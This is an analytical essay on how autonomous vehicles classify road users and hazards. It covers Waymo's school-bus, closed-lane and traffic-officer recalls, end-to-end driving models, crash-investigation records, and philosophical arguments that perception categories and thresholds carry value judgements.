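On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. A recall query examines whether an earlier remedy was adequate. According to the agency's opening document, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), NHTSA had identified "a large number of reported incidents" of Waymo vehicles passing school buses that had their lights flashing or stop arms out, and "a majority" of them happened after 17 November 2025. The agency keeps the total number of incidents confidential. It will also look for the causes of the later ones.

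The public counts are hard to reconcile. Waymo's recall filing lists 12 citations, all between 25 September and 14 November 2025. The query lists eight citations from the Austin school district. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the Austin district documented 19 violations and schools in Atlanta documented six. In one of the Austin cases, the vehicle stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

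In a letter quoted by School Bus Fleet, the Austin district complained of five violations after 5 November 2025, the day Waymo wrote to reassure it about the software. Installation only began that day, so some of those vehicles may still have been running the old version. Unfinished installation can't explain the incidents in January.

Waymo replied to the query that it has made "significant improvements" and has had no citations since March. This recent record is encouraging, but a rough calculation suggests that the original fix had a limited effect. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before 17 November, and there were about 12 weeks of school between that date and the following March. If incidents stopped in March, and more than half of them came after the fix, the weekly rate in those 12 weeks must have been more than three-quarters of the earlier rate. The fix would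 then have cut violations by less than a quarter, and a later change by Waymo must have stopped the rest.

If incidents instead continued at a steady, lower rate until November 2026, the later period contains about 35 school weeks, and most incidents could have come after the fix even if it cut the rate by 70 per cent. Both versions assume that the vehicles met about as many buses each week, and a citation isn't the same as an incident. NHTSA has the counts needed to determine how the rate changed.

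The Austin district had asked Waymo to stay off the roads while its buses were running. Waymo declined, and Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the company considered its software fixes sufficient. Koopman lists other steps Waymo could have taken, such as putting safety drivers in the cars or using online bus-tracking software to keep away from the buses. Bus tracking suits rule-dependent categories well because a school district knows where its buses are and when they will stop, so a vehicle doesn't have to learn everything from its cameras.

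### Closed freeway lanes

Closed lanes are the clearest example of why avoiding objects is not enough. If cones 30 centimetres wide stand 40 metres apart along the edge of a closed lane (an invented but realistic spacing), more than 99 per cent of that edge is empty. An occupancy grid would correctly mark the gaps and the lane behind them as free, up to the point where people are working.

Waymo filed a recall of 3,871 systems in June 2026 because its vehicles had entered freeway construction zones. In Phoenix, one vehicle on a day in April and five more on another day drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. Waymo names excessive priority for other hazards as one possible cause. If that was the cause, the fault resembles the school-bus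 fault, because in both cases the software may have assigned the right category but ranked it too low.

The June remedy improved the recognition of construction zones and ranked them above other freeway hazards. It also made the vehicle slow down when it detected that it might already be in one. Waymo added more remote assistance for vehicles that enter a zone, and better advance information about planned closures. That information can keep a vehicle off a closed ramp even if its cameras miss the sign, but only if the closure was planned and the road authority keeps to its schedule.

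The vehicles began returning to freeways on 25 June, but by autumn they were entering closed lanes again. Citing the next recall filing (26E086), Rivers reports eight such incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none with a collision or an injury. The fault now affected both the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's system, a total of 4,488 vehicles. Some press reports gave 3,871, the number from the June filing.

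Two of the autumn events led California to act. On 5 November, three Waymo vehicles entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another came upon a traffic break on Highway 280 and tried to overtake the patrol cars running it, going briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked it. The vehicle detected the patrol cars well enough to try to go around them, which is a sensible manoeuvre if the planner treats them as slow traffic.

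California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless vehicles from freeways on 11 November. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reported that the department based its decision on "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones", despite earlier corrections. The restriction applies to Waymo's permits for both commercial service and driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reported that it will last until Waymo corrects the problems. Waymo then stopped freeway driving in its other markets. It had no permanent remedy for closed lanes when it filed the recall.

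The ban seems justified. Nobody had been hurt, but construction workers depend on the closure for protection, and if a vehicle ignores it at 65 mph, they are safe only if the vehicle detects them in time. Waymo had also reported once before that the problem was fixed.

### When the officer disappears from view

Waymo filed a second recall on the same day in November, over manual traffic control. 界面's *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车* (2026), a Chinese news report on NHTSA's notice, describes vehicles that stopped for an officer's hand signal but might not stay stopped. The notice covers 4,488 vehicles running software that predates a 17 September 2026 update. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) adds that the recall followed a collision in which a Waymo vehicle had obeyed an officer until something temporarily obstructed the officer,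 presumably blocking the vehicle's view. Waymo finished updating the fleet on 6 November, two weeks before it filed.

An officer's order to stop remains in force when a lorry drives between the officer and the car. The software therefore has to remember the order separately from the person who gave it. Let $S_t$ be 1 if the vehicle is under an order to stop at time $t$, and 0 if it isn't:

$$S_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{stop signal at } t \\ 0 & \text{release signal at } t \\ S_{t-1} & \text{neither} \end{cases}$$

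Under the third line, an officer's order stays in force when the car loses sight of the officer. A system that recalculates the order from each new camera image would cancel it as soon as the officer left view, much as Uber's software in Tempe lost a pedestrian's past movement when her label changed. The public accounts don't show whether Waymo's software worked this way. The same rule suits a school bus, where the release comes when the lights go off and the stop arm folds in.

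If only an officer's release can cancel an order to stop, a vehicle will wait forever when the officer leaves without releasing it. The designer has to add another way to end the wait, such as a time limit after which the vehicle contacts remote assistance, but the time limit brings back some of the original risk.

The software must also decide whose signals count. Hogan asks what a robotaxi should do if the person waving it through a red light isn't a police officer. Someone in a high-visibility vest could be a construction worker with authority over one lane, a crossing guard with authority over one crossing, or a helpful passer-by with no authority, and their gestures look alike. A cautious designer could make the car obey anyone who signals "stop" but require much better evidence of authority before it obeys "go", since obeying a false "stop" usually only causes a delay, although this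 would let a prankster hold up a robotaxi fairly easily.

Research benchmarks give developers little help here, since neither nuScenes nor Argoverse 2 scores people who direct traffic as a class of their own.

### Rule violations and the crash record

Waymo responds to criticism of these incidents partly by pointing to its overall safety record. The company says it has far fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers, and Rivers cites its figure of 95 per cent fewer serious crashes. A reduction close to that size would matter far more to public health than a few dozen illegal passes of school buses.

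Crash statistics are a poor measure of how well a vehicle follows these rules. Waymo reported no collisions from the behaviour behind the school-bus recall or from the closed-lane incidents of October and November, so none of these events would appear in crash counts. The proper comparison is how often human drivers and Waymo vehicles pass illegally when they encounter a loading bus. Waymo's safety board looked at human rates before it decided on the school-bus recall, but the filing doesn't give them. Koopman's back-of-the-envelope estimate is that Waymo was "perhaps 10x worse" than human drivers. He doesn't show his calculation, and the Austin buses carry cameras that catch violations that would go unrecorded in other cities.

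A reader who commented on Koopman's article objected that it may be worth accepting a vehicle that is much safer overall but worse in a few rare situations. This is a good argument against taking robotaxis off the road, but a weaker one against restricting them on freeways or near school buses at loading times, because those limits leave most of their driving, and most of the safety benefit, in place.

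ADS faults also spread differently from human errors. The five drivers who passed the bus on East Oltorf Street each made their own decision, and a fine may change the behavior of the driver who receives it. A fault in an ADS release is present in every vehicle that runs it, which is how seven cars could drive into closed lanes on a single day. A working correction can reach all the affected vehicles within a couple of weeks.

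## Driving systems without a fixed list of classes

The Tempe crash involved the classes "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and Waymo's school-bus recall involved a category called "priority vehicle". Engineers chose and named all of these. A newer design, end-to-end driving, doesn't need such a list. One neural network takes in sensor data and produces a path, or a steering and braking command, without having to name objects in between.

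Vision-language driving models build on networks that are trained on large numbers of images and texts and can describe a scene in ordinary words. They don't need a fixed list of classes, so a model can output "a man carrying a ladder" even if no engineer listed ladders. Some also plan the vehicle's path. Waymo's research model *EMMA* (2024), for example, turns camera images into a planned path, a set of detected objects and a road layout, all written as plain text.

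### How these systems learn to drive

Developers usually begin with imitation. The network receives a few seconds of recorded driving and predicts a path, and training reduces the distance between that path and the one the driver actually took:

$$\sum_t \lVert x_t^{\text{pred}} - x_t^{\text{driver}} \rVert^2$$

Here $x_t$ is the vehicle's position at time $t$. Nobody has to draw boxes around pedestrians in the recordings. If the recorded drivers slow down for wheelchair users, the network can learn to do the same.

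But the network may not learn this if wheelchair users are rare in the training data. As an idealised example, suppose one clip in 100,000 shows a wheelchair user crossing, and the network's path is wrong by 3 metres in that clip. This adds only 0.03 millimetres to its average error, so a network could ignore wheelchair users and still score almost perfectly. Developers therefore search for rare clips and train on more of them, which requires some description of what to look for.

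In *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), NVIDIA, which makes chips and software for automated vehicles, describes using rules to find training clips of 16 kinds of situation, such as yielding to vulnerable road users and steering around construction objects. Developers now apply some categories when choosing training data instead of building them into the vehicle's software.

Categories also remain in the training labels. Alpamayo-R1 first learned to predict paths, then learned from 700,000 clips to write a short reason before each path. Each reason had to refer to a closed list of 15 driving decisions. Annotators could add new kinds of cause, but the suggested labels for important objects included "vehicle", "pedestrian" and "cyclist". Finally, reinforcement learning rewarded sound reasons, paths that matched them, and smooth, collision-free paths.

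The 15 decisions include following something that moves with the traffic and yielding to something that has priority. A vehicle should yield to a person pushing a bicycle across a lane. A network that chose to follow instead would repeat the Tempe software's mistake, even if it never labelled the person a bicycle.

### What the leading developers say they run

Tesla describes the purest version of this approach. In *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future*, its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy (2025), said that the network driving its cars no longer performs explicit perception of vehicles or road boundaries. The network can still predict them as extra outputs, which may help it learn, but only the control actions matter in the car. He argued that the interface between perception and planning loses important information. In one of his videos, a Tesla waits for the last of several chickens to cross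 a road. In a later talk, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Elluswamy (2026) ridiculed the idea of a developer writing an "ontology for what does the bird want to do".

Tesla's engineers use the extra outputs to trace errors. If a car parks too close to another car, they can check whether the network misjudged the shape of the space. Both talks use hand-picked videos, so they are decent evidence of the overall design but weak evidence of how often the system fails.

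Waymo combines the two approaches. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), training can adjust every part of its model to reduce errors in the final output, as in an end-to-end system. But the model also outputs explicit objects, their attributes and a road layout, which Waymo uses to check the driving on board, run simulations and grade the results. A vision-language component helps with unusual scenes. If a vehicle ahead is on fire, the lanes beside it may be clear and an occupancy grid would show them as free, but the vision-language component can prompt the car to turn around.

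Waymo doesn't let its vision-language model steer the car. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes such models as too slow for real-time control and too weak at spatial reasoning on their own. A separate onboard layer checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. Neither post explains how that layer uses object classes, or what happens when a proposed path conflicts with the object list.

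Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* points out that both companies now train end to end, but Waymo also describes an independent check that Tesla's talks do not mention. Waymo was describing this check by December 2025, yet its cars drove into closed freeway lanes in both the spring and the autumn of 2026. If the check was running on those cars, it either failed to recognise that the lanes were closed or didn't give the closure enough weight.

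NVIDIA's software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA also pairs an end-to-end system, which does the main driving, with a "parallel classical safety stack." The company's largest driving model, Alpamayo 2 Super, has 34 billion parameters and is meant to run mainly in the cloud, where NVIDIA says developers can use it to train smaller models for cars. Its test results therefore don't show how a car performs on the road.

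The British company Wayve is harder to assess because two published descriptions of its technology are too general to show whether its software still produces object labels or checks its paths separately. Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world* describes a single AI that can drive different vehicles, trained on tens of petabytes of data. A funding announcement from the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, one of Wayve's investors, mentions a "safety-by-design architecture".

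### Results on rare objects and situations

The most relevant public test is *WOD-E2E*, by Waymo's researchers (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025). It contains 4,021 clips of situations that make up less than 0.03 per cent of driving. One category covers debris, animals and abnormal roads, including flooded ones. Human raters scored three possible paths for each scene out of 10, and a model scores well if its path is close to a highly rated one. The lowest possible score is 4.

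| Type of end-to-end model | Scores of the models tested |
|---|---|
| Small network that predicts the path directly | 7.54 |
| Diffusion models, which refine random paths into plausible ones | 7.72 and 7.78 |
| Language-based models that write out their reasoning first | 7.56, 7.74 and 7.99 |

The best model used language, but another language-based model barely beat the small network. A score near 8 is less reassuring than it sounds, because raters start at 10 and deduct 2 points for a safety violation. The scores combine all kinds of scenes, so they don't show how well any model handles a mattress or a deer.

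The test probably leaves out some of the strangest objects. Xu and colleagues found the clips using existing detection and tracking labels, searches with Google's Gemini model, and human review. An object that both the labels and the searches missed would have had little chance of being included.

NVIDIA's experiments compare Alpamayo-R1 with a version trained on paths without written reasons. On difficult recorded scenes, the best of Alpamayo-R1's six predicted paths was off by 0.87 metres on average over about six seconds, compared with 0.99 metres for the simpler version. In 75 difficult simulated scenes, Alpamayo-R1 left the drivable area in 11 per cent of cases, compared with 17 per cent for the simpler version. Close encounters fell from 4 to 3 per cent, a difference of about one scene and well within the margin of error. The other road users in the simulation replayed their recorded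 movements, so they couldn't react to the car.

None of these experiments includes a modular system. Waymo's vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, told Axios in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety standard at its scale. Elluswamy, by contrast, claims that modular systems have a low performance ceiling. Each man was defending his own company's design, and neither gave figures from a direct comparison. A fair comparison would give both designs the same sensors, training data and rare scenes.

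### Boundaries without labels

Removing the list of classes does not remove the boundaries. Let $b(x)$ be the braking that a network commands when it receives sensor data $x$, and let $b^*$ be the level that counts as a real response to a hazard. The boundary is then the set of inputs where

$$b(x) = b^*$$

Any system that brakes for a child but drives over a shadow has a boundary between the two somewhere. In a modular system, part of that boundary is a rule about scores and labels that engineers can read and change. In an end-to-end network, the boundary depends on millions or billions of learned parameters, and engineers mostly have to find it by trying different inputs. Requirements are also harder to write for such a network. Without classes, it can't be required to keep a pedestrian in the same class, so the developer has to specify how the planned path may change instead.

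An open vocabulary doesn't solve this either. A model may accurately describe "a woman walking a bicycle across the road", but the description protects her only if it affects the car's path.

A learned planner's behaviour can mislead people about the reasons for its decisions. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, studied a planner that learned its driving decisions from data but isn't fully end-to-end, because it receives a list of detected objects. They added a layer of named concepts, such as "Close to Cyclist", that every decision had to pass through. In one road test, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone and the operator assumed the cone was the cause, but the car still stopped after the team removed it. The concept display showed that the planner was responding to a stopped vehicle that didn't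 exist (Tomov, 2026, *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*). The layer changed driving performance by less than 1 per cent, but it reintroduces a list of named categories.

Supporters of end-to-end driving reasonably reply that the abrupt switch between labels causes much of the harm. A network can represent someone as partly like a cyclist and partly like a pedestrian, and adjust its braking gradually. It also has no rule that deletes a person's earlier positions when her label changes, so it could not lose tracking history the way the Tempe software did. But the network needs video from several moments. Xu and colleagues' simple baseline model uses only the current camera images, so it can only estimate how a person is moving from her appearance.

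A gradual response is possible but not guaranteed. As an idealised example, let $s$ run from 0 for someone clearly riding a bicycle to 1 for someone clearly pushing it, and suppose the braking follows

$$b(s) = b_0 + \frac{b_1 - b_0}{1 + e^{-k(s - 0.5)}}$$

The middle 80 per cent of the change in braking happens over a range of about $4.4/k$. That range is 0.88 when $k = 5$, which is most of the way from riding to pushing, but only 0.04 when $k = 100$, so the change is almost instantaneous along that scale. Ordinary imitation training does nothing to keep $k$ small.

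Some decisions can't be gradual. Suppose a car should pass a mattress on the left when the mattress lies towards the right of the lane, and on the right when it lies towards the left. If the car's path shifted smoothly with the mattress's position, the car would drive straight over the mattress at some position in the middle. The car has to switch sides abruptly at some position or else stop.

Developers could test the reply in simulation by taking one recorded scene, gradually changing a cyclist into a person pushing a bicycle, and plotting the braking that an end-to-end system and a modular one plan at each step. They could also measure how far each system's plan jumps from one frame to the next. If the end-to-end system's plans changed more smoothly and the system was at least as accurate, the reply would be largely right. The tools seem to exist, since Tesla's learned simulator can already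 alter a recorded highway scene so that one vehicle cuts in front of the car. Elluswamy showed individual replays of this kind but no systematic series.

### What investigators could recover after a crash

For the Tempe crash, the NTSB could list a class and a predicted path for every important moment. An investigator of an end-to-end system would have different records, depending on what the developer chose to save.

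| Record | What it could show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Original sensor data | What the network received | The car may keep only part of it, or a compressed copy |
| Planned paths and commands | When the car began to respond | Gives no reason for the response |
| Extra outputs, such as objects and traffic lights | Whether the network could identify the person | The path may not have depended on them |
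| Written reasoning | A stated reason for the manoeuvre | It may be missing, or may not match the path |
| Log of a separate safety check | Which paths the check rejected | Some systems may have no such check |

Written reasoning looks like the best substitute for a log of classes, but it can misdescribe what the car plans to do. Before reinforcement learning, the reason given by NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 matched its planned movement 62 per cent of the time. Training that rewarded only the quality of the reasons raised their average grade from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but the match fell to 53 per cent. When training also rewarded the match, it rose to 85 per cent. The remaining 15 per cent includes reasons that the checking program couldn't interpret, so not all of them were contradictions.

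The model may also not have written out its reasoning. Elluswamy said that Tesla's model can reason in words when necessary, but doing so all the time would take too long. In Alpamayo-R1, writing the reasons takes 70 of the 99 milliseconds needed for each plan. An investigator could question the model after the crash, but its answer would be a new output, not a record of what happened.

Object labels can mislead in the same way. In another test Tomov describes, the car detected a cyclist and stopped, apparently as intended. The concept display indicated that the learned planner was not basing its decisions on the cyclist, and later analysis found that a backup system had braked. If the log had recorded only the detected cyclist and the braking, the planner would have appeared to succeed.

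Replaying the crash is more promising. With the original sensor data and the exact version of the network, investigators could rerun the last seconds before a crash, then remove the bicycle or brighten the street and see whether the planned path changes. The NTSB published no comparable test of the individual rules in Uber's software, so an end-to-end system could be easier to investigate in this respect. If a model generates paths partly at random, investigators also need the original random seed, the number that makes a run repeatable. NVIDIA's example code for Alpamayo 2 Super sets one.

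Storage shouldn't prevent a car from keeping uncompressed camera images of the last 30 seconds before a crash. In an idealised calculation, seven 5-megapixel cameras at three bytes per pixel and ten frames a second produce about 1 gigabyte of images every second. Thirty seconds would take up about 32 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory card.

Getting access to the system is the harder problem for investigators, because the developer owns the network and often the specialised computer that runs it. After the Tempe crash, Uber reran the crash data on its own newer software and reported the result to the NTSB. Investigators would need to run the original network themselves to test an end-to-end system independently, or at least choose the changes to the scene and watch the developer run the tests.

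## What makes a perception category value-laden

A perception category is value-laden when the boundary between it and another class depends partly on a judgement about what matters and how much. Whether engineers write that boundary down or a network learns it from recordings, better sensors and more data can't fully settle where it belongs, as they eventually will for some other categories.

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky uses a stricter definition in *Value-laden*, an entry on the AI alignment reference site Arbital. He calls a category value-laden when nobody could reliably tell what belongs in it without a lot of complicated information about human goals. One of his examples is "important side effect". Suppose a cancer drug raises a thyroid hormone and serotonin by 5 per cent each. A chemist can measure both changes equally well. But if only the serotonin changes how the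 patient feels, most people would call that change important and ignore the other, and chemistry alone doesn't explain why.

"Pedestrian" is a milder case. Human bodies look enough alike that a network can learn to recognise most of them from examples, without information about why people matter. Values affect only borderline cases, for example in how sure the software must be before it treats a shape as a person. The damage score that Waymo's software gave a utility pole is much closer to being value-laden in Yudkowsky's sense, if it estimates how bad a collision would be.

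### Four neighbours that are easy to confuse with it

Setting the boundary of a vague category involves values when its position affects people. Drizzle turns into rain at no exact point, and a meteorologist can draw the line at any convenient figure without wronging anyone. But if a robotaxi company withdraws its cars when drizzle becomes rain, the choice of figure affects people.

The boundary of a context-dependent category changes with the subject or the purpose. A large dog, for example, is smaller than a small horse. The philosopher John Dupré pointed out that botanists once put onions and garlic in the lily family, where a cook would not expect them. The botanist's and the cook's ways of sorting plants are both sound, and once the purpose is clear, facts about the plants determine nearly every case.

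For rule-dependent categories, such as a closed lane or a loading school bus, lawmakers have usually weighed the interests already, and the vehicle has to determine what they decided. A developer who sets a pedestrian threshold has no such decision to look up.

Philosophers, following Bernard Williams, call "cruel" and "brave" thick concepts because they describe and evaluate at once. Anyone who calls an act cruel both describes the suffering and condemns it. Calling someone a pedestrian does not judge them. A perception class can therefore sound neutral even when somebody drew its boundary by weighing one person's safety against another's convenience, which makes its values easier to overlook than those in "cruel".

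### The argument in four steps

The case for calling perception classes value-laden runs as follows.

1. The class an object receives changes how the vehicle acts.
2. Misses and false alarms fall on different people and differ in gravity.
3. Sensor data alone fix neither the list of classes nor the threshold for assigning one.
4. So whoever sets the list and the threshold trades some people's interests against others', knowingly or not.

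The first step is true of any system whose behaviour depends on how it classifies objects, as the Tempe crash showed. The argument doesn't apply to a category boundary that doesn't affect how the vehicle acts.

The second step is also fairly well supported. A pedestrian bears most of the harm from a missed detection, while a false alarm delays the passengers and may injure someone in the car behind. In The Wall Street Journal's *How Will Self Driving Cars Learn to Make Life and Death Choices* (2024), the anthropologist Melissa Cefkin says that such decisions "become ethical when you think about whose interests are you serving". Shai Shalev-Shwartz, chief technology officer of the driving-technology company Mobileye, says in the same article that the trade-off between safety and speed affects 99 per cent of the moral questions about automated vehicles. An essay from the Brookings think tank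 likewise argues that ordinary design choices matter far more than the trolley problem, the thought experiment about whom a vehicle should hit when it must hit someone.

The third step needs more support. Suppose a developer runs a pedestrian detector on the same recorded drives at three thresholds and gets these results, which are invented.

| Threshold | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 100 |
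| 0.3 | 5 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 5,000 |

Studying the recordings for longer won't show which row is best. Going from 0.5 to 0.3 prevents 15 misses but adds 900 false alarms, or 60 for each miss prevented. Going on to 0.1 prevents three more misses but adds about 1,333 false alarms for each. A developer who chooses 0.3 therefore acts as if one miss were as bad as somewhere between 60 and 1,333 false alarms. A new sensor that reduced both kinds of error would be better however they were weighed, but developers would usually still have to choose between rows.

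The developer may have copied 0.3 from example code without thinking about any of this, but the choice can still be value-laden. Ward, in *What does it mean to say that science is value-laden?*, separates four things the phrase can mean. Values can motivate a choice, justify it or cause it, or the choice can affect things that people value. Values needn't have motivated the developer, but the threshold still affects people, and a developer who had to defend it would need to explain why preventing one miss justifies 60 false alarms.

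Ward also examines the "randomizer reply", which holds that a scientist could in principle avoid value judgements by leaving such choices to chance. A developer who chose the threshold at random would keep personal values out of the selection itself. But people on the road would still bear the consequences, and the developer would need to justify choosing at random.

### Rudner, Douglas and the risk of being wrong

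The third step comes from philosophy of science. In 1953, Richard Rudner argued that scientists have to make value judgements because no evidence ever proves a hypothesis completely. They have to decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept a hypothesis, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would demand much stronger evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is not defective, because a mistake about the drug could kill people.

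Carl Hempel later coined the term "inductive risk" for this danger of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. He held that values only help decide how much evidence to demand for a hypothesis and are not themselves evidence that it is true.

Hempel discussed the final decision to accept a hypothesis, but Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), finds the same risk much earlier in research. Her best example is very close to image labelling. In 1978, toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of rats that had received dioxin, a toxic pollutant, for two years. Pathologists examined slides of the rats' livers and counted the tumours. The same slides were evaluated again in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency and in 1990 at the paper industry's request, and the counts differed each time.

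The seven pathologists of 1990 had a new classification system meant to make such judgements clearer, but they still disagreed and settled the disputed slides by majority vote. Calling every borderline growth harmless would make dioxin look safer than it might be and leave the public to bear the risk, while calling every one cancerous might make industry pay for needless regulation. Maine relaxed its rules after the 1990 count.

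One remedy is to hide from the pathologists which slides came from dosed animals, so that their mistakes fall evenly on both groups. Douglas supports blinding but explains that it couldn't fully work here because the higher doses had visibly damaged the livers. The pathologists could recognise those slides, which contained most of the borderline growths. Similarly, annotators of road images can't avoid seeing that a blurred shape might be a person with a pram. If shapes like that are harder to label than people walking alone, a rule for doubtful cases will affect some road users more than others.

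Douglas adds that where there is almost no chance of error, considering its consequences makes no difference. This limit applies to vehicles too, so labelling a bus in daylight at ten metres requires no ethical judgment.

### Could perception just report probabilities?

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, thought Rudner's reasoning was sound but counted against its own premise that scientists accept hypotheses. In his example, a doctor wants to inoculate a child and a vet wants to inoculate a pet monkey from the same batch of polio vaccine. The probability that the batch is free of active virus might be high enough for the monkey but too low for the child, so a scientist who simply declares the batch "safe" or "unsafe" will mislead one of them. Being cautious doesn't solve the problem, because a standard strict enough for the child is too strict for the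 monkey. Jeffrey concluded that the scientist should report the probability and let the doctor and the vet decide for themselves.

In driving, this means the perception software should report "30 per cent pedestrian" and leave all the weighing of harms to the planner. This is largely right as engineering advice, because the best braking threshold changes with the traffic. A threshold fixed inside the classifier will sometimes be wrong, much as a single verdict on the vaccine was wrong for either the child or the monkey.

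The objection is weaker when applied to the list of classes. Jeffrey took the hypotheses as given and asked what to do with them. A perception system assigns probabilities only to the classes on its list, and somebody has to write that list first. If it contains "pedestrian" but not "child", the planner can't allow for a 40 per cent chance that the pedestrian is a child. A longer list helps, but annotators' time is limited, so a developer must still decide which distinctions to include.

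The argument is more evenly balanced for labels. Suppose ten annotators look at a dim shape and four of them think it is a person. Under majority voting the label becomes "not a person", and a network trained on many such shapes learns to score them near 0, although the annotators' disagreement suggests a score closer to 0.4. A defender of Jeffrey can reply that the developer should use the four-in-ten vote as the training label. That would recover most of the lost information, but it would require asking ten people about every doubtful image. It also wouldn't help when the annotators all follow the same flawed rule, such as one that leaves a pushed bicycle out of the person's box.

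The training loss, the quantity that training tries to minimise, can also contain values. Developers sometimes make errors on people count more. If $p$ is the true probability that an object is a person, $q$ is the network's score and $w$ is the extra weight on people, the average loss is

$$-\big[\,w\,p\ln q + (1-p)\ln(1-q)\,\big]$$

and the score that minimises it is

$$q = \frac{wp}{wp + 1 - p}$$

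When $w = 10$, an object with a 10 per cent chance of being a person scores about 0.53. Jeffrey's defender again has a good answer, because anyone who knows $w$ can work backwards from 0.53 to 10 per cent.

That calculation assumes a network that can match the true probability everywhere, which real networks can't do. The weights also influence which objects a network of limited size learns to score accurately, and later correction can't recover accuracy the network never learned. Even setting $w = 1$ isn't neutral, because it counts every example equally, so a group with few examples has little effect on training. This may be partly why detection rates differ between groups of road users.

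Rudner objected that a scientist who reports a probability of $p$ has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is $p$. Jeffrey replied that the scientist needn't accept that hypothesis either, but he counted this among the weightiest problems for his account and admitted that his difficulties might be fatal to it. Engineers face a practical version of the problem when they compare a classifier's scores with real frequencies in a finite test and have to decide whether the match is good enough for public roads. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, defends Rudner's conclusion for scientific advisers, partly by examining the form in which they have to communicate their results. A perception system also has to put its results into a fixed form. It may propose thousands of possible boxes in each image, and if it discards the low-scoring ones to save time, it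 has applied a threshold before the planner receives anything.

Douglas replies to Jeffrey that scientists take many of these risks early, where the people who use the results can't see them. That seems true of perception too. Jeffrey's proposal is still useful as advice to keep the braking threshold out of the classifier, but it doesn't make perception value-free, because the class list, the labelling rules and the uneven accuracy remain. It also doesn't refute the fourth step of the argument, because the planner's designers then make the trade-off.

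### Why nobody can fully specify "pedestrian"

ISO 26262, the main automotive standard for malfunctions in electronic systems, assumes that a developer can state completely what each safety-related component must do and then check the design against that statement. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) ask what that statement would be for a component that recognises pedestrians. They cite evidence that rules alone can't define human categories like "pedestrian", which also need examples.

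A training set is a poor substitute for a specification because it covers only the examples in it, which may not represent the unlimited number of other cases a specification covers. Salay and Czarnecki reviewed the methods that ISO 26262 recommends, giving more weight to those it recommends strongly. They found that without a specification, only about half of the verification and testing methods could still apply, even if engineers could interpret the software. With a specification but a network that nobody can interpret, nearly all the testing methods could still apply, but only about a quarter of the verification methods could.

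Developers who can't fully define a category such as "pedestrian" must rely on partial rules, and choosing those rules can involve a value-laden trade-off. Difficulty of definition alone doesn't make a category value-laden, since "dog" and "chair" are just as hard to define. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) suggests that if a pedestrian must be less than 9 feet tall, software could use that limit to filter out false alarms. The limit would remove many lamp posts, but it could also remove a parade performer on stilts. A developer who uses it to delete detections puts avoiding false alarms ahead of the performer's safety, probably without having thought of such a performer. It would be safer to lower the object's score and keep it on the planner's list.

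*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022) takes another approach, using human vision as the reliability requirement for machine vision. This avoids having to define a pedestrian, since people can recognise one without a definition. But somebody still has to choose which images to use and how often the system may fail where a person would succeed. The approach also sets no requirement for things people can't see.

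Under newer standards, developers mostly have to justify the risk that remains. ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs without any malfunction, for instance when an algorithm works as designed but the design isn't good enough. Developers have to test the conditions they know trigger dangerous behaviour and search for others until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, extends this kind of work to AI components and their training data. UL 4600 requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe for its intended use. It sets no single pass mark for perception.

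Writing a safety case for perception is difficult. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) notes that if engineers can't fully specify a perception system, they can't fully verify it, so their tests remain incomplete. *The missing link* (2021) deals with the part of the safety case that must connect a perception component's performance to the safety of the whole vehicle.

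None of this removes the value judgement. ISO 26262 defines safety as the "absence of unreasonable risk", and no sensor can measure what is unreasonable. A safety case is still better than a copied threshold, because the developer can write down the trade-off and an assessor can object to it.

### A person lying down, a costume and a plastic bag

"Pedestrian" classes exist largely to help predict movement, but a person lying unconscious in the road moves no more than a sack of cement. For prediction alone, the two could share a class. They need different classes because everyone agrees that hitting the person would be much worse. Yudkowsky gives a stranger example of the same problem, in which programmers teach a system the category "person" using ordinary people, rocks and shoes, and the system then encounters a frozen human brain that someone hopes to revive. By most physical measures the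 brain is more like a rock than a person, but whether to protect it depends on considerations that the training examples didn't cover.

The person in the road is a much easier case than the brain, because nobody disputes the answer. A developer can add examples of people lying down and require the vehicle to avoid them. But the developer has to think to do this, and one who is concerned for people will think of it sooner than one who looks only at the statistics of ordinary traffic.

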